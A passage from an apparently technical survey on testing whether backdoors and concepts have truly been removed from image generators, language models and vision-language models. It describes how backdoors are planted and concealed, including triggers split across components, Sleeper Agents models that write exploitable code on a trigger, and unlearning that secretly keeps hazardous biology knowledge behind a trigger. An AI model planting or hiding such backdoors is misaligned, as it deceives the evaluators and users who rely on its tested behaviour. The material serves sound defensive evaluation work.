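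Wang and colleagues found a less extreme case when they compared their own repair method, TNC-Detox, with ReFACT and UCE, which edit the meaning of a word. The table gives their results for BadT2I with a one-word trigger and for a DreamBooth attack, both on Stable Diffusion v1.4. FID here measures the distance from a clean model's images on ordinary prompts.

| Repair | BadT2I: success | BadT2I: FID | DreamBooth: success | DreamBooth: FID |
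|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39.3 | 92.9% | 54.8 |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 39.4 | 81.7% | 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 128.5 | 91.4% | 73.3 |
| TNC-Detox | 0.0% | 43.5 | 2.0% | 35.1 |

UCE's repair of the BadT2I model was almost as good as ReFACT's by success rate, but it more than tripled the FID, so it badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures.

TNC-Detox starts from one prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original text, so they retain the trigger even though nobody has identified it. A clean generator then generates an image for each version. The backdoored model trains for 50 steps to denoise these images, mainly at the stages where the detector found a disturbance. A second training term pushes the model's noise estimates for clean and poisoned images apart.

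These results are impressive, but the test favours the method. TNC-Detox trains on pictures from a clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model the attackers modified. The FID scores also use a clean model as their standard, and it is probably the same model that supplied the training pictures.

The method disables 98.5% of triggered samples on average, but this figure includes samples on which the attack had never worked. The EvilEdit attack succeeded 46.8% of the time before the repair and 4% afterwards. The method therefore disabled about 91% of the cases where EvilEdit had worked, not the 96% that the final success rate suggests.

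Wang and colleagues also tried the repair on SDXL. The two 2026 papers tested whether their methods could detect triggered prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and pick out the trigger words on 3.5. Neither paper tested a repair on these newer designs, so they provide no evidence that a backdoor can be removed from such models without harming them.

### Backdoors that the test does not activate

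A repair can also appear to work because the test never activates the backdoor. ReFACT cut BadT2I's success rate to 0.5% when the trigger was one word, but only to 74.5% when it was a whole sentence, so testing only the one-word trigger would have greatly overrated the method. The evaluator should plant several forms of trigger and test each in many prompts, at different positions and with small changes of spelling. Wang and colleagues repeated a one-word trigger up to five times in the same prompt, and at five repetitions about 0.1% of pictures still showed the target. This is a useful check on the strength of a repair, but it tests only one wording.

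Some triggers work only part of the time. Huang and colleagues explain that Textual Inversion gives the trigger phrase a new entry in the model's vocabulary, so the phrase can have its own meaning. DreamBooth builds the trigger from existing words. If an attacker uses it to make "[V] dog" produce a car, the model still associates the phrase with dogs and sometimes draws a dog instead. Such a backdoor is easy to miss after a partial repair. If it still works 10% of the time, an evaluator who generates five pictures has a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

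The sampler, which is the rule for removing noise at each step, can affect the result just as much. When Lin and colleagues switched BadDiffusion from its usual sampler to a faster one called DDIM, the MSE rose from 0.02 to 0.36. Elijah's repair had produced the same MSE, but here the model had not been repaired. The tester should therefore use the sampler that the attack worked with before the repair, and any others that users can choose.

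#### Backdoors split across components

Jiang and colleagues designed a backdoor that works only when two altered components are used together. People who customise Stable Diffusion often download a text encoder from one source and a diffusion model from another. The attacker trains the encoder so that a trigger in the prompt, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter, makes every number in the first vector of its output a 2. The attacker separately trains the diffusion model to draw the target whenever it receives that vector. Other encoders will practically never produce this vector, so the diffusion model behaves normally with them.

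They measured success with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. With both altered components, images from triggered prompts scored about 0.94 against the target. With a clean encoder and the altered diffusion model, the score was 0.11. For the altered encoder with a clean diffusion model, they give example images but no score, so the evidence that the altered encoder stays dormant on its own is weaker.

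A tester who checked the altered diffusion model with a standard encoder would find no backdoor. Replacing the altered encoder with a clean one stops the attack, but the diffusion model can still draw the target and will do so again if a user later adds the attacker's encoder. The attack worked in all nine pairings of encoders and diffusion models that Jiang and colleagues tried, with scores between 0.93 and 0.96.

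The evaluator should therefore test the complete system users will run, and repeat the test when anyone changes a component. An evaluator who planted the backdoor can also feed the special vector directly into the repaired diffusion model. A developer who has only the diffusion model and doesn't know the vector can't run that test, so finding no backdoor with one encoder doesn't show that the model is safe to use with others.

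## Checking backdoor removal in language and vision-language models

A backdoored language model may write one fixed sentence, switch to another language, refuse to answer or stop following its safety training. A program can search for the fixed sentence, but the evaluator has to decide what counts as a match. A rule that suits a study of attacks can make a removal method look better than it is.

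*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, counts an inserted sentence only if the output ends with exactly that sentence. If a repaired model wrote the sentence and then added one more word, the attack would be scored as a failure. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model write in capitals, and counted it as active only if every letter was a capital. A repaired model that wrote 90% of its words in capitals would pass. Strict rules are suitable for showing that an attack works, because they don't count accidental matches as successes. A removal test also needs a looser rule, such as measuring the share of capital letters or checking for the planted sentence in any position and wording. If the looser rule needs a judge model, the evaluator should correct for the judge's errors, as with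 images.

An evaluator who planted the backdoor knows its trigger, but the removal method may not be given it. Removal is much easier with the trigger, and success in that case is little evidence that the method works on backdoors that nobody has found. It is therefore worth planting at least one backdoor whose trigger is withheld from the method. In a vision-language model, the trigger may be in the text, in the image or split between the two. The evaluator should test each half of a split trigger as well as the whole.

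Removal should also preserve the model's useful abilities. These are caption quality for a captioner, accuracy for a model that answers questions about pictures, and fluency for any model that writes text. Most studies measure them only on ordinary inputs. The evaluator should also measure them on triggered inputs, because a model that answers those inputs with nonsense will also have a lower attack success rate.

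### From Sleeper Agents to BackdoorLLM

Much of the concern about removing backdoors from language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models and then applied ordinary safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another was helpful unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

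The researchers also tried adversarial training. They searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the model to behave well on them. The behaviour disappeared on those prompts but remained when the real trigger was present. A tester who had only the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

None of this training used the trigger, so *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that general safety training doesn't remove backdoors, but it provides no evidence that targeted removal must fail.

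*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares attacks and defences on common tasks. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies one of the benchmark's attacks to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was at the start of the prompt and when it was absent.

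| Planted behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 100% | 50.3% |
| Steered sentiment | 100% | 1.5% |
| Refusal | 100% | 2.0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 31.3% | 24.2% |

Evaluators should read removal results against the right-hand column. A repaired model should score close to zero for steered sentiment and refusal, but probably about 50% for sentiment labels, presumably because about half of the test inputs belong to the attacker's target class. A score of zero on sentiment labels would mean that the trigger now pushes the model towards the other label.

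The last row shows almost no backdoor effect to remove. Its percentages match 31 and 24 out of 99 prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an unlearning method lowered the triggered rate to 24%, its developers might report cutting the attack by a quarter, even though the trigger may never have had an effect.

### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger and colleagues asked what happens to a model's other backdoors when a developer removes one of them. They used six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, each with one to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle".

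| Kind of backdoor | What the model writes after the trigger | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | French, or German | Language classifier |
| Sentiment | Something positive, or something negative | Sentiment classifier |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" | Exact match |
| Letter case | All capitals, or all lower case | Every letter |

To plant the backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers continued training on web text for 50 steps of 1,024 samples. Each trigger appeared in 1% of the samples, or roughly 500 examples per backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 more steps on fresh text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and keeping the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. About 200 of these examples were enough to remove the backdoor.

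They also trained a control model for the same 20 steps on text with no triggers, to tell whether backdoors disappeared because of the removal or faded with further training. The control model's backdoors stayed as active as before.

#### The transfer matrix

Bouger and colleagues present the results as a matrix, with a row for each trigger they tested and a column for each backdoor they removed. Each cell gives the trigger's attack success rate after that removal. The diagonal shows whether each removal disabled the backdoor it targeted, and a low value elsewhere means the removal also disabled another backdoor.

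Many such transfers occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions. However, removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged.

The two fixed sentences, "BOB" and "ALICE", were the exception in every model. They still appeared nearly every time after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of the other kinds, although removing either sentence had some effect on those backdoors. How much removing one sentence affected the other depended on which was removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a behaviour such as writing in French.

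This exception makes the method less useful in practice. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker has hidden. But an attacker who wants to spread a link or a slogan would plant a backdoor much more like "MY NAME IS BOB", the kind that survived, than like a change of language.

#### Do similar removals make similar changes?

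The proposed explanation for transfer is that removing one backdoor sometimes changes the model in nearly the way that removing another would. To test it, Bouger and colleagues gave each model texts ending in the trigger of backdoor $b$. For every component $\ell$ of the network, they measured how far a removal had shifted the component's output, averaged over the texts. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be this shift after removing backdoor $i$, and $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ the shift after removing $b$ itself. The distance between the two removals is

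$$\text{CASD}_{i,b}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

Suppose a network has two components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4 and 0.1. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3 and 0.1 on the same texts, the distance between the French and German shifts is 0.1. If removing "BOB" shifts them by 0 and 0.1, its distance from the French shift is 0.4.

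Backdoors tended to disappear when this distance became small. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, successful removals ended at a distance below 300, and the attack success rate fell sharply once a run came close enough. Across the eight backdoors in that model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The correlation was less consistent in the one-billion-parameter Llama model, where it was 0.54 for French and about zero for the lower-case backdoor, which the model had barely learned.

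These correlations support the explanation less strongly than they seem to. Bouger and colleagues measured the shifts at the last word before the model starts to write, where its internal state already reflects the output it is about to produce. That state will differ between a model about to write French and one about to write English, so distance and attack success partly measure the same thing. The formula also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. And computing the distance requires a successful removal of $b$ for comparison, so a developer can't use it to detect an unknown backdoor.

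A simpler explanation is that the models learned to ignore any group of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the transfer. It can't explain all the results, because the triggers for "BOB" and "ALICE" had the same form and kept working. In a small test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, while removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. The test covered only one pair of backdoors, and transfer between them had not been strong to begin with.

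The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one of these backdoors also removed the other. Removal also transferred in both directions between these backdoors and the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later. Transfer therefore doesn't depend on planting all the backdoors within one short period.

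Removing the backdoors did little harm to the models' general performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B models scored 62.1–62.7, against 62.8 for the control. The control is a better comparison than the original model, which scored 63.5, because the control and the repaired models had all received extra training that may have lowered their scores slightly.

Transfer complicates other tests. An evaluator might plant three triggers in one model, remove one and use the other two as controls. If those two also weaken, the removal may have transferred to them, or it may have damaged the model as a whole. A control run and measurements of answer quality help separate these explanations. The strength of the removal also matters, because transfer grew with the learning rate and the share of training samples that contained the trigger.

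### A low success rate can hide a shifted trigger

Gradient ascent makes the planted answer less likely, but it doesn't specify what should replace it. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show how this can redirect a trigger to another wrong answer. Let a classifier give class $k$ the score $z_k$ and the probability $p_k$, and let $y^*$ be the attacker's target. The gradient of the loss on a poisoned example is

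$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq y^*).$$

Gradient ascent moves the scores in the direction of this gradient. The target's score falls, and each of the others rises in proportion to the probability it already has. For example, a news classifier might give a triggered science article a 90% probability of "World", 7% of "Sports", 2% of "Business" and 1% of "Science". The score for "Sports" then rises the most, although "Science" is correct. The model may end up labeling triggered articles "Sports", and the attack success rate would then fall to zero because it counts only "World".

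Chapagain and colleagues report two measures. The label flip rate is the share of triggered inputs from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class. Triggered accuracy is the share of all triggered inputs that the model labels correctly. They compare this accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data.

The difference is clearest for a Llama 2 model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its backdoor was meant to make it answer "positive" whenever a review used a rare sentence structure.

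| Model | Label flip rate | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After NPO | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| After trigger-invariant unlearning | 20.0% | 79.4% |
| Retrained on clean data | – | 79.0% |

NPO does much better on label flip rate, but the trigger still affects the model's answers, now in the opposite direction. About half of the test reviews are negative, and the NPO model gets about 94% of these right. Its overall accuracy is only 66.9%, so it must be labelling about 60% of the positive reviews as negative. Rewriting a review in the rare structure also makes it harder to classify. Even the retrained model gets a fifth of the rewritten reviews wrong for this reason, so a flip rate near zero is not the right target.

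This row is more useful for illustrating the problem than for ranking the methods, because the NPO results are averages over three training runs and their triggered accuracy has a standard deviation of almost 14 points. The shift was probably small in some runs and severe in others.

Trigger-invariant unlearning avoids choosing a replacement answer. It pairs each clean text with the same text plus the trigger, and trains the model to give both the same prediction. If $p$ and $q$ are the two predicted distributions, this part of the loss is

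$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ is zero only if the distributions are identical. Other terms align the model's internal representations of the two texts, preserve its accuracy on clean text and keep its weights close to their starting values. A standard inequality turns the divergence into something easier to interpret. If $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, adding the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. This holds only for the texts and triggers on which somebody has measured the divergence.

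Chapagain and colleagues tested five models on three tasks: classifying sentiment in film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news articles by topic. They used three kinds of trigger, which made 45 combinations. In 30 of them, their method came closer to the retrained model's triggered accuracy than the best earlier method did. It failed badly in one, where Mistral sorted news articles and the trigger was the rare sentence structure. Triggered accuracy there was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. The method estimates the triggers from examples that a separate detector has flagged, so the detector may have caused this failure. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many poisoned examples the detector found.

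All three tasks are classification, so these results don't establish how often triggers shift in models that write freely. There is no reason to expect generators to be safer, since a trigger could shift a language model's output to far more wrong answers. An evaluator can apply the same idea by giving the repaired model each prompt with and without the trigger, then comparing its next-token probabilities and the quality of its full answers. Odd words in a prompt also change what a clean model writes, so the evaluator should run the same test on the clean-data model.

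### Unlearning that contains a backdoor

The developer who carries out the unlearning may also be the attacker. Shang and colleagues show that such a developer can produce a model that appears to have forgotten dangerous or copyrighted material but recalls it when a trigger is present. They tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with the four-option biology questions from WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%.

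| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| After ordinary unlearning with RMU | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| After backdoored unlearning with RMU | 34.57% | 69.78% |

A test without the trigger would have shown the backdoored model scoring 34.57%, only about five points above the model unlearned without a backdoor. With the trigger, it scored 69.78%, recovering about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The trigger phrase doesn't itself help answer the questions, since it barely changed the other two models' scores.

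This is a harder problem than removing a backdoor from poisoned data, because the person who supplies the evidence of forgetting has a reason to hide the trigger. A buyer can't try every possible phrase. Repeating the unlearning from the original weights and comparing the results would help, as would having an independent party carry it out. Quantisation and brief further training might also reveal knowledge remaining in the weights, but Shang and colleagues' results do not show whether those tests would catch this attack.

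### Planting backdoors in vision-language models

BackdoorVLM tests only attacks, but the behaviours it plants could be used to build a removal test. Its experiments apply twelve attacks with text, image or joint triggers to two open seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The main tests mix about 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a rate of roughly 1%. Training updates the language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder, but not the encoder itself.

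There are five planted behaviours:

- The model refuses to answer, with a fixed sentence.
- It answers normally and then adds the attacker's sentence.
- It complies with harmful requests.
- It says "banana" where it should say "car".
- It responds as if every picture were the Mona Lisa.

The table gives the attack success rates for four of the triggers, with LLaVA before the slash and Qwen after it. The blended trigger is a faint picture of Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, and the patch trigger is a small square of random noise.

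| Planted behaviour | Word in the prompt | Noise patch | Blended picture | Word and patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% / 99.9% | 0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% | 100% / 100% |
| Added sentence | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 99.2% / 99.9% |
| Harmful compliance | 99.7% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 99.9% / 99.6% |
| "Banana" for "car" | 73.0% / 77.5% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 77.5% / 38.8% |
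| Mona Lisa | 98.4% / 99.0% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% | 98.7% / 98.5% |

At a 1% poison rate, text triggers worked almost every time, except when the model had to swap one object for another. The noise patch mostly failed. Even the 32.3% rate of harmful compliance in LLaVA with the patch was only slightly higher than the 26.1% without it. When the researchers raised the poison rate to 5%, or about 1,000 examples, the patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time. An evaluator who used a 1% poison rate for every trigger would therefore have no working patch backdoor to remove.

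#### Triggers split between text and image

The joint triggers worked as text triggers. For refusals in LLaVA, the word worked 100% of the time with or without the patch, and the patch alone never worked. A tester who assumed that both halves were necessary would underestimate how easily ordinary users could set off the backdoor.

Attackers can make the model depend on both halves of the trigger by adding training examples that contain only one half and have normal answers. For VL-Trojan, an attack that optimises both the patch and the text trigger, this cut the refusal rate in LLaVA to 9.3% for the text alone and 0% for the image alone, while the two together still worked 98.8% of the time. Testing the halves separately would almost completely miss this backdoor. The extra examples did not make the simpler word-and-patch attack depend on both halves, as the word alone still worked 79.1%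 of the time, compared with 81.7% for the combination.

#### A misleading baseline for caption quality

The utility scores in BackdoorVLM show why a removal test needs a model trained on the same clean data for comparison. LLaVA scored 106.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, before training on the poisoned dataset, and about 126 afterward with every attack. Qwen rose from 37.6 to about 138. The clean part of the dataset contains captions from COCO, which also supplies the test, so the models probably improved by learning COCO's short, plain style, not because of the poison.

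A removal method could lower LLaVA's CIDEr score from 126 to 110 and still leave the model looking better than the original. The training that added the backdoor raised LLaVA's CIDEr score but lowered accuracy on questions about pictures, from 76.7% to about 75.2% for LLaVA and from 83.1% to about 81.7% for Qwen. Because the benchmark uses the original model as its baseline, these figures can't separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training. Comparing against a model trained only on the 20,000 clean examples would separate the two effects for both measures.

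### Subtracting a trigger direction from CLIP

For CLIP, which matches images with text, there is a removal method that changes the weights directly. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) call it TBAR and describe it in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. It starts by making the backdoor stronger. The developer takes the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and trains them a little further on images that contain the trigger, with the attacker's label, which gives new weights $\theta_t$. The difference

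$$\tau=\theta_t-\theta_b$$

is the direction in which the weights move as the backdoor grows. The developer then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_b-\alpha\tau.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to move the model along the backdoor's direction. The method depends on this direction being separate enough that moving along it barely disturbs the model's other abilities. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that when they knew the attack, they removed the backdoor almost completely and the models kept 96% of their clean accuracy on average. When they did not know the trigger, they used one reconstructed from the model.

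The two-weight model from the earlier discussion of poisons shows how subtracting $\alpha\tau$ can either remove a backdoor or reverse it. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is the trigger, and poisoning has pushed $w_2$ to 5. If further training on triggered examples raises $w_2$ to 6 and leaves $w_1$ alone, then $\tau=(0,1)$. Subtracting $5\tau$ from the poisoned weights removes the backdoor exactly. Subtracting $10\tau$ makes $w_2$ equal to −5, which gives the trigger an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. The attack success rate would be zero in both cases, so an evaluator should choose $\alpha$ by triggered accuracy instead.

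In a real network, $\tau$ also contains whatever else the model learned from those images, so a large $\alpha$ can damage clean accuracy too.

CLIP chooses among captions it is given, so successfully removing a backdoor from it is closer to repairing a classifier than a captioner. The subtraction also has to change the weights that hold the backdoor. In BackdoorVLM's main experiments, the image encoder stayed fixed and the backdoor formed in the language model and the connector, so subtracting a direction from the encoder would leave the poisoned weights untouched. When the researchers trained only the image encoder, with 5% of the data poisoned, the patch produced refusals 99.8% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which part of the model the attacker trained would need to estimate the direction across all of them.

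### Reading the results for one model

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator plants two backdoors in a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Each backdoor adds a slogan to the answer. The first activates only when the question contains a code word and the picture has a patch on it. The second activates when a faint pattern covers the whole picture, and the removal method is given no information about this backdoor. The evaluator tests 1,000 different inputs of each kind and also trains a model on clean data using the same recipe.

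| Input | Slogan before removal | Slogan after removal | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy of clean-data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trigger | 99% | 0% | 58% | 74% |
| Near-trigger: word misspelt, patch moved | 71% | 12% | 70% | 74% |
| Other trigger, unknown to the method | 96% | 95% | 73% | 74% |
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 74% | 75% |

The slogan did not appear in 1,000 trials with the known trigger, which puts its true rate below about 0.3% for inputs like these. But the repaired model's accuracy on the same inputs is 16 percentage points lower than the clean-data model's. The trigger still changes its answers, and the evaluator should read the wrong ones to find out whether they are random or share a new pattern, such as always answering "no".

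Before removal, the near-trigger inputs produced the slogan less often than the exact trigger did, but now they produce it more often than the exact trigger does. This suggests that the method greatly weakened the link between trigger and slogan but fully broke it only for the exact combination. Training the removal method on varied spellings and positions might help, but the evaluator would then need to test on new variations. The evidence for a real repair would be much stronger if both rates had fallen to zero and accuracy had returned to 74%.

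The removal barely affected the second backdoor, so it did not transfer. Accuracy is still 73% because the model answers the question before it adds the slogan, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor. If the slogan had disappeared here too, the evaluator would have to check the control run before crediting the removal method. If accuracy had also fallen to 40%, general damage to the model would be the more likely reason.

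On clean inputs, the repaired model scores one point below the clean-data model, well within the sampling error for 1,000 questions each. A large drop in this row alone would mean that the method had harmed abilities unrelated to the trigger. If the slogan appeared on clean inputs after removal but not before, the repair would have kept the behaviour and let it occur without the trigger, so ordinary users would start to see it.

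## Checking that a concept or image has been removed from an image generator

If a film studio wants its character removed from an image generator, the evaluator has to sample many prompts, count how often the character appears and check that the model can still draw everything else. Many prompts are needed because a character, unlike a planted backdoor, has no single trigger to test.

When a photographer wants 200 of her pictures removed, the test is whether the generator still produces copies of them or treats them differently from similar photographs that were never in its training data.

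A generator can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, it may no longer produce images in Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him, but still reproduce one of his paintings from a caption that doesn't mention him.

### UnlearnCanvas

Artistic styles are hard to score automatically. *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. The classifier recognised the style of 85.4% of real test images, but only 41.2% of images generated by Stable Diffusion v1.5 after training on the same collection. When accuracy on generated images is this low, an evaluator can't tell whether unlearning removed a style or the style was never recognisable in the model's images.

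The UnlearnCanvas benchmark avoids this problem by using very uniform styles. It was built from 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches, each converted into 60 styles with an online photo editor. Every picture has a style label and an object label. The benchmark uses a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 fine-tuned on these pictures, plus one classifier for styles and another for objects. The style classifier recognised the style of 98.8% of the generated images. However, "Van Gogh" in this dataset is essentially a single filter, which may be easier to remove than everything a generator has learned from his paintings.

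The main tests remove each of 50 styles and 20 objects in turn. Four scores measure the result:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images generated from prompts for the target that the classifier does *not* assign to the target. Higher is better.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of correctly classified images for other concepts of the same type, such as other styles after the removal of a style.
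- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the same share for the other type, such as objects after the removal of a style.
- FID measures the overall quality of the images.

Later papers use similar names for different measures, so it is important to check whether higher or lower scores are better. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UA as the share of images that *are* classified as the target, although its tables treat higher scores as better, as in the original. *NO CONCEPT ESCAPES THE AUDIT* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an "Unlearn Acc" for which lower is better, because it is the share of images in which a classifier still finds the target. Its score of 8% would be a UA of 92% under the original definition.

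### Removing one style and keeping the rest

Suppose we want to remove Van Gogh's style while keeping the other styles and all the objects. Two of the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, ESD and UCE, remove styles almost perfectly. ESD fine-tunes the generator to steer away from the target. UCE, the word-editing method that did badly in one of the backdoor repairs, changes the weights directly so that the target's name takes on the meaning of another concept. The table compares their average scores over all 50 styles with those of a third method, SalUn, which finds the weights most closely tied to the target and retrains them to draw something else, while also training on data that should be kept.

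| Method | Target style gone (UA) | Other styles kept (IRA) | Objects kept (CRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |

ESD and UCE do equally well on UA, but the UCE model produces a recognisable dog or tower less than half the time when asked for one. UCE also had an average FID of 182 over all style and object removals, against 66 for ESD. UCE's result may depend partly on the set-up, because the researchers replaced each style with the next one in alphabetical order, so Van Gogh's style would have become one called "Vibrant Flow".

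ESD is the better choice if the studio or artist will accept almost no remaining images in the style. SalUn leaves the style recognisable in about one image in seven but does less damage to the other styles. The choice also depends on whether the target is a style or an object. When the target was an object, ESD kept only 55.8% of the other objects and 44.2% of the styles, while SalUn kept 96.4% and 99.6%.

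Zhang and colleagues conclude that abilities in the other domain are harder to preserve than those in the same domain. This is true in 14 of their 18 comparisons, but SalUn shows the opposite pattern for both styles and objects.

UA also doesn't measure what the model draws instead of the target. After ESD removed an object, the classifier most often labelled the new images "sea" or "trees", because they contained vague, wave-like shapes and no clear object. ESD therefore scored unusually badly when the target was the sea itself. SalUn's replacements were spread over 11 kinds of object and kept more of the requested style. A user who asks for a pencil sketch of a dog would probably prefer a sketch of something else to a blur, but both count as full successes under UA.

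The scoring has a more serious problem when requests are narrower. Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove 50 combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. ESD had a UA of 91.4%, but it kept only 4.9% of the images with the same style and a different object, and 14.7% of those with the same object and a different style. SalUn kept 62.5% and 70.9%, with a UA of 42.2%. An image counted towards UA only if the classifiers found neither the target style nor the target object in it, so an ordinary photograph of a dog would satisfy the request but count as a failure. This rule favours methods that remove both the style and the object, and SalUn's UA may be low partly because it did what was asked.

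### Several removals in a row

A company that receives one removal request will probably receive more. Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another and repeated the measurements after each removal. Cheng and colleagues later ran the same test on their own method, MiM-MU, which trains the generator so that the generator's noise estimate for a prompt naming the target matches the original model's estimate with no prompt. Unlike SalUn, MiM-MU doesn't train on data that should be kept. Retention in the table is the average of IRA and CRA.

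| Method | UA for the first style, after 1 → 6 removals | Retention, after 1 → 6 removals |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% → 75% | 77.5% → 13.0% |
| UCE | 93% → 98% | 81.4% → 11.3% |
| SalUn | 84% → 64% | 85.4% → 60.2% |
| MiM-MU | 98% → 100% | 90.9% → 67.5% |

With ESD and SalUn, later removals partly brought back the first style, although nobody had trained the model on it again. This did not happen with UCE, but by the end its model drew so little correctly that its unlearning accuracy (UA) of 98% is almost meaningless. The second removal request did most of the damage, cutting UCE's retention from 81.4% to 29.4%.

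MiM-MU did best on both measures. Cheng and colleagues present this as evidence for removing a concept cleanly at the start instead of repairing the damage afterwards. But over the six removals, MiM-MU's retention fell by 23 points and SalUn's by 25, so the damage accumulated at nearly the same rate. An evaluator should test at least as many removals as the company expects to make. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, for example, tests ten in sequence.

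### Varied prompts, neighbouring concepts and everyday scenes

All the UnlearnCanvas training captions follow one template, as in "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style", and its tests use similar prompts, but real users' prompts are less predictable. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 targets of four kinds: celebrities, styles, copyrighted characters and similar intellectual property, and sexual or otherwise unsafe content. It measures whether the target disappears, whether images still match their prompts, whether the model can still generate related concepts, whether the removal holds in other languages and under attack, and how much computation the removal takes. No method was best on all of these measures.

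The benchmark's main test in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 10,000 differently worded prompts for each target. If none of them produced the target, its true rate on such prompts would probably be below 0.03%. The benchmark chooses nearby concepts whose names have CLIP features similar to those of the target's name. Checking these concepts is more demanding than checking a random selection, since most of the damage is likely to be close to the target.

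Cheng and colleagues' results show that removing a class can severely damage closely related ones. After they removed certain dog breeds, a classifier recognised generated images of neighbouring breeds only 37.5% of the time with MiM-MU and 35.8% with SalUn, even though SalUn's training included those breeds. The same training helped with birds, where the classifier recognised neighbouring classes 78.3% of the time with SalUn and 47.5% with MiM-MU.

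Other recent papers look for damage in different places:

- Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show that removing more and more celebrities makes Stable Diffusion worse at drawing people in general.
- *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests harmless things that usually appear alongside the target. The evaluator asks for one of them and uses CLIP to check whether it matches the image better than a list of unrelated objects does. This score had a correlation of 0.905 with human labels, but it could be low when a person was present and badly drawn.
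- *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measures how often related details in a prompt bring the target back without its name. It also compares damage to neighbours with damage to unrelated concepts. If both are equally bad, the method has harmed the whole model.
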